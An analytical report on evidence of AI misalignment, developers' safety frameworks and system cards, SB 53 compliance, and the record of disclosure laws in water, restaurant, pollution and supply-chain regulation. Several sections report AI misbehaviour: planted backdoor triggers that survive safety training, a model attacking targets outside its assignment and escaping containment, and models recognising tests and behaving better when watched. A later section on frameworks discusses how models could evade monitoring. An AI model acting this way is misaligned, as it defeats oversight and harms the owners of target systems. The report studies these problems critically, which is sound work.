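The paper's title also claims that this misalignment comes from training a model for too long. The evidence supports this fairly well for code but not for medical advice. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere, and in five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. All 12 models trained on medical advice became misaligned, on average when they had learned less than 40% of the task, and stopping early never avoided this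 without losing more than 10% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to reckless medical advice being too close to the harmful behaviour they were measuring. A model misaligned through overtraining is still misaligned, although the title suggests otherwise.

These results suggest that the same mistake in the training data could do more damage in a larger model, so developers may have to check their data more carefully as models grow. They do not show that larger models misbehave more after normal training.

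### The effort needed to correct a model

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much extra training it takes to bring a bad behaviour below a fixed level. He assumed that this effort follows a power law:

B = aN^α

B is the computing power needed for the correction, N is the size of the model, and a is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly B grows with N. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to model size, correction takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Canale preregistered the study, publishing his method and his rule for interpreting the results in advance.

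His main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows what each exponent implies for a tenfold increase in model size.

| Behaviour | Estimated α | Canale's verdict | Computing power needed for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | Gets relatively easier | 0.9 times as much |
| Stating risky aims, such as a wish for power | 0.48 | Gets relatively easier | 3 times as much |
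| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion (sycophancy) | 0.89 | Undetermined | 7.8 times as much |

Before any correction, the behaviours changed with model size in different ways, which a single measure of "alignment" would have hidden. Agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Risky aims showed no clear trend and stayed between 37% and 48%.

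The favourable exponents may not hold for frontier models. The effort rose faster among the larger models. For risky aims, the exponent was 0.71 when Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, and his estimate for the largest models was close to 1. The result for false answers is also due in large part to large models having fewer of them to correct. When he instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, and his paper is a single-author preprint.

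In his most worrying test, he trained models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret phrase appeared, then tried to remove the habit with ordinary safety training. When the safety training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the habit in models of all five sizes. Without the phrase, up to 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes. The design made removal harder, because the safety training could counteract the planted behaviour but could not edit it directly. Still, the result supports the worry that safety training corrects only the faults developers can see.

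### Comparisons of recent models

AISI has compared two OpenAI models from 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to attack these targets, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off for Astra.

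Astra completed the attack 4.6 times as often as Sol, but the results don't show how much of the difference came from willingness and how much from skill. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would produce almost exactly these results. Astra might instead have been more willing and only slightly more skilful. Either explanation is bad for the owner of a target system, but the remedies differ. A developer would change the model's training to address willingness and strengthen containment to address skill.

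Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits far less often than Opus 5 did, but the company rated its misalignment risk higher than that of the less capable Opus 4.6. Because the two comparisons use different baseline models, they cannot prove that a better-behaved model is more dangerous.

### What would settle each claim

The experiments do not support a general rule that more capable models misbehave more often on a given task. On the rule-breaking benchmark, larger models did better in one family and may have done worse in another. Some kinds of bad behaviour increased while others decreased. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

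To settle this claim, an outside body would have to give successive models the same realistic tasks, plus a set that is hard for each model, and record attempts separately from successes. It would also need many more runs than current benchmarks use. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without misbehavior.

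Known incidents increased in 2026, and the true total probably rose too, because people used agents more. Nobody can yet show how much of the increase came from better detection and more disclosure. Random sampling would help, because it does not depend on what users choose to post or companies choose to announce. Suppose a developer's agents perform 50 million tasks in a quarter and outside reviewers examine the records of 100,000 chosen at random. If they find 20 incidents, the best estimate for the quarter is 10,000, with a plausible range of about 6,000 to 15,000. Repeating the review every quarter under the same rules would show the trend, although reviewers would still miss misbehaviour that an agent had hidden well.

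The claim that incidents will do more harm has the best support, but most of that support comes from a few events in one summer. The July attack involved a highly capable model, an environment that failed to contain it, a task that called for hacking, and filters that OpenAI had turned off. Public accounts do not show how much each contributed. Arnold and Llerena list facts that would help, such as how hard the environment was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice. The investigators could not supply all of these facts. They saw records for only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

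METR wants independent investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Investigators could also simulate the July environment and run older models in it. If the older models escaped and did as much damage, weak containment would be the main explanation. If they tried and failed, the attack would be much stronger evidence that harm grows with capability.

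## How complete and reliable the published documents are

Developers supply much of what outsiders know about misalignment. Nearly half of the incidents in METR's catalogue came from Anthropic's system cards. The value of a duty to publish therefore depends on how good the documents are. Several groups of researchers have scored them. Readers can usually find out what a developer promises, but can rarely tell whether the promise is adequate or whether the developer has kept it.

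### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them against limits, reduces them, and decides who is responsible.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest for governance (75% against 20%) and narrowest for risk analysis (39% against 17%). Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but researchers are still working out how to measure the risks of AI.

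Some of the omissions are basic. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether staff followed the frameworks, so a company could raise its score just by adding promises, and a careful company with a terse document would score poorly. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote this study, and other experts might weight them differently. But Stelling and colleagues give reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

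### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

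| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

All nine companies received higher grades for information sharing than for existential safety, and Anthropic had the largest gap between the two. Judging the companies' safety by their openness would therefore overrate it.

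Some of the indicators are only loosely related to either. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could have good safety practices and disagree with that statement.

The survey may also have affected the ranking. The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer it. A company that does not answer loses marks directly and gives the graders less evidence, so readers cannot tell from the grades whether its practices are poor or it communicates poorly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, thinks the index does not suit its approach.

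The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only openness. The average score in its 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had added new questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

### The White House and Seoul promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House. They scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average score for the commitment to protect model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

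A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected its weights. The company may have guarded them well and kept its security measures private, which is sensible. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' promises than that the companies broke them.

The Seoul promise is easier to check because part of it was to publish a framework. Four companies joined the original sixteen, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty had apparently published nothing that METR would count ten months after the deadline they had accepted. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence in 2026.

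Companies also promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks exceed their thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept this promise unless its thresholds are precise.

### How precisely frameworks define loss of control

Since SB 53 passed, the largest developers have written frameworks specifically to satisfy it. Anthropic was the first major developer to do so, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California law and the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

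Both companies address cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also addresses harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. The EU's Code covers harmful manipulation, but California's law does not. Loss of control is a demanding test of a framework because developers know less about measuring it than about measuring hacking skill.

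OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert's impact on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.

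xAI took a different approach and set a number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they do not believe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that xAI's safeguards against loss of control did not correspond to that threshold.

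| Document | Threshold for loss of control | Measurable? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers of autonomy and ability to evade monitoring | No figures | Safeguards tailored to the model, but none listed for a particular tier |
| Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible | No figures | A report on the model's capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
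| xAI's framework, November 2025 | Dishonesty in at least half of MASK cases | Yes | No safeguards linked to the threshold |

Anthropic says its legal framework, which is separate from the voluntary policy in the table, also sorts models into tiers for sabotage and loss of control.

OpenAI's second tier applies only if a model can evade detection "reliably". If a model slipped a hidden flaw past its developer's monitors in 30% of attempts, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it met that standard. xAI's rule is unambiguous, but it measures the wrong thing, because a model that answers test questions honestly might still escape its developer's control. A model that lied in 49% of cases would also pass.

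A framework can be both precise and relevant, at least for some risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets one of its cyberattack thresholds at the ability to solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It lists the protections a developer needs before building a model with that ability and before releasing it. METR does not claim that these protections are sufficient, but an outsider with access to the model could test whether it had reached the threshold.

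A similar threshold for loss of control might count how often a model can sneak a flaw past monitoring in 1,000 attempts. But a model capable of deceiving its developer might deliberately fail the test. That is a fair reason for OpenAI to call its tiers exploratory, though exploratory tiers leave the public with little to hold the company to.

OpenAI's framework also leaves the company discretion over consulting outside experts and covering internal use. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" expert advice, without committing to do so. The framework covers released models, but covers models used internally only "in some cases". The risk with internal use is that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use, but not as thoroughly as a release. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout the older frameworks,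 often in passages about the most important decisions, such as whether to pause.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An unclear sentence in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework led to the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards it had promised. The group read the framework as requiring protection against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, whenever a model received that rating.

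OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

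Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could know the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and expert judgement.

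Readers can judge the wording by comparing the framework with the system card, but they cannot judge the model's autonomy, because they have access to neither the model as OpenAI tested it nor the discussions of OpenAI's internal advisers. If a court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, the case would depend on evidence that only OpenAI holds.

Good faith may not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to misleading statements. A developer that sincerely misread its own framework might still have failed to follow it.

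OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, but says that this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder for the state to enforce.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach of SB 53 especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the attack on Hugging Face, not the alleged breach.

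### Weakening a commitment lawfully

A company can rewrite a promise in its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Anthropic's voluntary policy is an example of how much a company can change this way.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards, and kept only a narrower promise to delay. Anthropic published its reasons with the new text and admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic replaced the old structure with, among other things, a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its progress against them.

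SB 53 did not govern this change, because Anthropic files a different document under the law. If the pledge had been in that document, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing the revised framework and its justification on time. The Attorney General could have sued if Anthropic had broken the pledge while it was in force, hidden the change or given misleading reasons for it. The law gives no power to reject a new version merely because it is weaker.

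The Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Such conditions can be circular. If each of two companies promises only to be no riskier than the other, a small increase in risk by one permits an increase by the other, and risk can keep rising without either company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues also warned of this collective rise in risk.

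Publication at least makes it easier to notice when a developer weakens its commitments, though it did not always do so. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped this promise without flagging the change in the main version history, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that it had changed how the levels work and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

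In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against either sophisticated insiders in general or insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company listed the change in its version history, but few readers would look in a footnote for a rule that can affect how well a model's weights are protected from employees.

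OpenAI now promises to record material changes to its legal framework in a public changelog, with justifications, within the 30 days that California allows. If OpenAI weakens another pledge, critics will be able to cite the dated change and dispute the company's stated reason. Whether this deters the company from weakening its pledges depends on how much it cares about criticism.

### Late and missing system cards

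Before SB 53, developers also decided whether to publish a system card at all, and when. Three cases from 2025 show the range:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later, having described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

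A large developer that did the same today with a frontier model would probably break California law, which requires the transparency report before or at release. Calling the release experimental would not obviously help, because a preview that the public uses for everyday work would be hard to fit into the law's exception for development and evaluation.

OpenAI's reason for omitting a card could still be valid under the law, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no report. Outsiders often cannot estimate the computing power well enough to dispute a developer's claim that a model falls below that threshold. A company could also easily meet the law's deadline with a brief summary on the day of release and publish a fuller card a month later, when most journalists would have stopped covering the model.

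Even complete and timely system cards are hard to compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cards have no standard structure, and that Google and Microsoft put similar information in other kinds of documents. If one company reports the share of virus questions its model answered correctly and another reports how much faster novices worked with its model's help, readers can't tell which model is more dangerous. The paper proposes a common format with numbered identifiers for known safety flaws, so that customers could check whether a developer had fixed a particular flaw. Its authors work for the software company Red Hat and write mainly with business customers in mind.

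### What the tests can miss

Even a complete and honest system card is only as reliable as the tests it reports. Those tests may understate what a model can do, because better prompts or additional software would improve its performance. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

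Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may recognise them. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* summarises. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then:

Measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × share of tests it does not recognise

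Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises half of its tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. The developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. If the next model also misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of its tests, the developer will measure 0.5%. The developer would then truthfully report a fivefold drop in measured misbehaviour in the new system card, even though the model would misbehave just as often for customers.

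A developer can try to correct for this by estimating how often the model recognises a test. Dividing the measured 0.5% by the 10% of tests that went unrecognised gives the real rate of 5%. But when the model recognises most tests, a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. If the model actually recognised 95% of the tests rather than 90%, the same measurement would imply a real rate of 10%. The correction also assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which may be wrong.

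Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem because most of the tasks in them are real, but developers publish these records less than any other kind.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

California and the EU both ask developers for some information about internal use, but neither specifies what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of information to disclose. The list applies to any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a released model that also helps train its own successor.

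| Subject | Questions a developer would answer | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? How do they score on tests of AI research skill? What share of internal computing do they use? | Whether the company has something much more capable than its products |
| Usage | What work do the models do? Do they run unsteered for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | How far a mistake or act of sabotage could spread before somebody noticed |
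| Safety measures | How does the company monitor the models? Has it tried to make a model fool the monitors? How often do models recognise tests? | Whether the company has reason to trust its monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What does it do after seeing worrying behaviour? | Whether anyone has the authority to intervene |

The questions about usage would add the most to what developers publish now. A system card may describe a model's skill at deception in detail without mentioning whether the model can change the code that trains the next one. A useful report would give both the total number of changes and the percentage that experts review, because the percentage alone could mislead. If experts review 95% of 10,000 changes in one quarter and 99% of 100,000 the next, the company can advertise better oversight even though the number of unreviewed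 changes has doubled from 500 to 1,000.

Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing some answers would help competitors, attackers or a misaligned model trying to avoid its monitors. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push rivals to do the same. They suggest that companies publish summaries, give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, and briefly delay making some facts public. Benchmark scores would be due with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

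Disclosure seems to require little extra work, since developers already run many of these tests and have volunteered some of the information. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff reported working about four times as productively with Mythos Preview. Companies will be less willing to admit that a model runs for days without supervision, and publishing only summaries cannot fully protect them from the resulting criticism. This is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, since the companies that supervise their models least have the most to lose by volunteering the information.

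There is some evidence that scrutiny of internal systems finds real faults. Anthropic gave David Rein of METR access to part of its internal monitoring and security, and he spent three weeks attacking it and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A reader could not have found them from a published summary, however detailed.

Employees could correct a false summary, but the law protects only some of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team who noticed that a system card misreported a test might have no protection. Outside auditors could compare the summary with the company's records. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

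## What compulsory publication has done in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence on whether compulsory publication changes what companies do comes from older laws. Their results vary widely. American water suppliers broke health standards about a third less often once they had to tell their customers. A famous finding that restaurant grades prevented food poisoning did not hold up. Laws that make companies describe their efforts against forced labour have no proven effect on forced labour.

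### From publication to changed conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies and described how a successful one works. People notice the new information, understand it and act on it. The company notices the change in their behaviour and reduces the risk in response. But a policy can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease.

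People tend to use information that is relevant to a choice they are already making, reaches them when they make it, and is easy to understand. Many disclosures meet none of these conditions. Since 1983, American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Even a worker who understood them might have no other job to go to.

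Publication works only if people notice the information, understand it and act on it, and the company then responds. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). At 50% each, all four succeed about 6% of the time.

Specialists can make publication more likely to change companies' behavior by reading the disclosures on everyone else's behalf. American banks must publish data on whom they lend to, and few borrowers look at it, but community groups have used it to document racial discrimination and negotiate with banks. Companies may also change before anyone reads what they publish. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the press and public had reacted to the figures.

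### Drinking-water reports

In 1996 Congress required every community water system to report to its customers each year on the quality of their water, including any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Systems serving up to 500 people only have to supply a report on request. Those serving 501 to 9,999 must publish theirs, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more must mail it. Systems serving at least 100,000 must also post it online.

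These cut-offs are useful to researchers because a town of 9,900 people probably has much the same water problems as a town of 10,100. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that utilities that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to Harvard's Transparency Policy Project.

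Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 systems nationwide. They matched each system above a cut-off with a similar one below it and compared how the two changed after 1998. At the 500-person cut-off, average violations per year fell by 0.023 in the larger systems and rose by about 0.016 in their smaller matches. The difference of 0.039 is about 31% of the larger systems' earlier average of 0.127. With further statistical controls, the estimate was about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. The separate effect of mailing the report was less certain, so the Massachusetts result for mailing may not apply everywhere.

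Baker and colleagues think preparing the reports most likely led utilities to improve their procedures, although they had no data on those procedures to test this. Customers probably did not cause the improvement. They cannot switch suppliers, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of household water use, so a family that changes to bottled water costs the utility almost nothing. Political pressure is also an unlikely cause, because the response did not vary with the county's income, racial makeup, education or voting habits.

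Some of the decline could have come from detecting less contamination rather than from having less of it. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the national database, and earlier research found that some water systems timed or chose their samples to avoid a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to collect paper records from more than 46,000 systems. They did look for signs that utilities were killing more microbes by adding more disinfectant, which creates chemicals that may cause cancer, and found none.

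Unlike SB 53, the water law also built on binding standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already set limits on contaminants, so a "violation" meant the same thing in every town. The studies measure what publicity adds to such standards, so they cannot show what it would do without them.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Cities within the county could choose whether to adopt it, and most did within a year.

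Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found evidence for every step of the chain. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Fung and colleagues presented the grades as a model, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, later introduced their own.

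Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, initially accepted the hospital result. While planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, they found that food-poisoning admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then reanalysed Los Angeles using 26 years of hospital data, compared with the five years Jin and Leslie had used.

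The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that began before the original data did and was fading when the grades were introduced. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern Californian counties, they found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading. Outside Los Angeles, food poisoning and other digestive illnesses were also moving in opposite directions, but the original model had assumed that they followed the same trend. With that corrected, food-poisoning admissions had fallen by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles and in its neighbours, leaving no difference to attribute to the grades.

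In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie stood by the fall relative to central and northern California but agreed that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues had tested for it and found no significant evidence.

They did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores. However, Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could cost a restaurant money. Without the hospital result, that explanation is possible again. Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

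The evidence that customers respond to disclosure is better. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another. It is much less certain that this prevented any food poisoning.

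### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every year, factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals must report how many pounds of each they released. Anyone can compare a factory's releases with those of its neighbours or with its own from earlier years.

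Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Publication could have this effect even if investors cared only about the lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules they expected pollution to bring.

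The size of the law's effect is uncertain. All the factories it covered began reporting at the same time, so researchers had no comparison group like the small water systems. Other rules, including the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, were also forcing companies to pollute less.

Factories also supply their own figures and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors in 2006 and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings. Totals by weight can mislead even when they are accurate. A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 100 pounds of another that is 50 times as toxic can report a 90% reduction, even though its releases have become five times as harmful.

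### Supply-chain and modern-slavery statements

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in force since 2012, requires retailers and manufacturers with worldwide sales above $100 million to publish "to what extent, if any" they take steps such as auditing their suppliers for slavery and human trafficking. The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires a yearly statement from companies with a turnover of at least £36 million. Under either law, a company that does nothing can comply by saying so. Neither law requires companies to publish how many cases of forced labour they found or what happened to the victims.

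This makes the laws' effects very hard to measure. Researchers can count the statements and grade their wording, but they have no outcome like water violations to compare before and after. The British act also set no direct fine for failing to publish, and an independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. Australia passed a similar law in 2018, and its official review in 2023 found no hard evidence that the law had yet made a meaningful difference to people in modern slavery.

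These laws may have done some good that nobody has measured. For example, a buyer who has to describe her company's audits may decide to carry some out. But a government that asks companies only to describe their policies will struggle to find out whether the laws have had this effect.

### The argument that mandated disclosure usually fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They surveyed research on how such laws perform and concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails". They mainly criticize laws that give ordinary people a standard document to help with an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. They argue that most people do not make decisions the way these laws assume, and that the laws work only if legislators, companies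 and readers all do an unlikely number of things well. Even when disclosure seems to work, they argue, its costs generally exceed its benefits and it drives out better regulation.

The argument fits the chemical data sheets well. It also fits the supply-chain statements, since a shopper would have to read one for every brand she buys. It correctly predicts that few water customers would make much use of their reports, but violations fell anyway, apparently because the utilities themselves changed their behavior. The argument applies poorly to the pollution inventory, whose main users were regulators, environmental groups and factory managers. A critic in The Regulatory Review accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of ignoring many situations where disclosure appears to work.

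Ben-Shahar and Schneider came to doubt the 20% fall in food poisoning credited to restaurant grades, and later evidence supports them. The grades had looked like the clearest exception to their rule, because a letter in a window is easy to use.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) claim in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure displaces better regulation, and they urge policymakers to ask which problems need regulation and what would help. Their claim is relevant to AI because California enacted SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a bill with a general duty of care. But Illinois added compulsory audits within a year of SB 53's signing, so disclosure has not obviously prevented stricter laws so far.

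### Who could act on a system card

System cards are long and technical, so their readers are likely to be professionals. The objection that lay people cannot cope with the information is therefore less serious than it is for mortgage disclosures. More often, the problem is that these readers have no reason to act on what they learn, or lack the power to.

| Reader | What they could do | Where the chain is likely to break |
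|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Buy a safer model | Price and quality matter more to them, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people |
| Insurers | Charge risky developers more, or refuse cover | They have no long record of losses from which to set a price |
| Investors | Sell shares or press managers to change | A card says little about future costs, and some developers are not listed |
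| Journalists and watchdogs | Publicise bad results and broken promises | They cannot repeat the tests or see redacted passages |
| Regulators | Sue over false statements or a breach of the framework | They cannot penalise a developer merely for having a weak framework |
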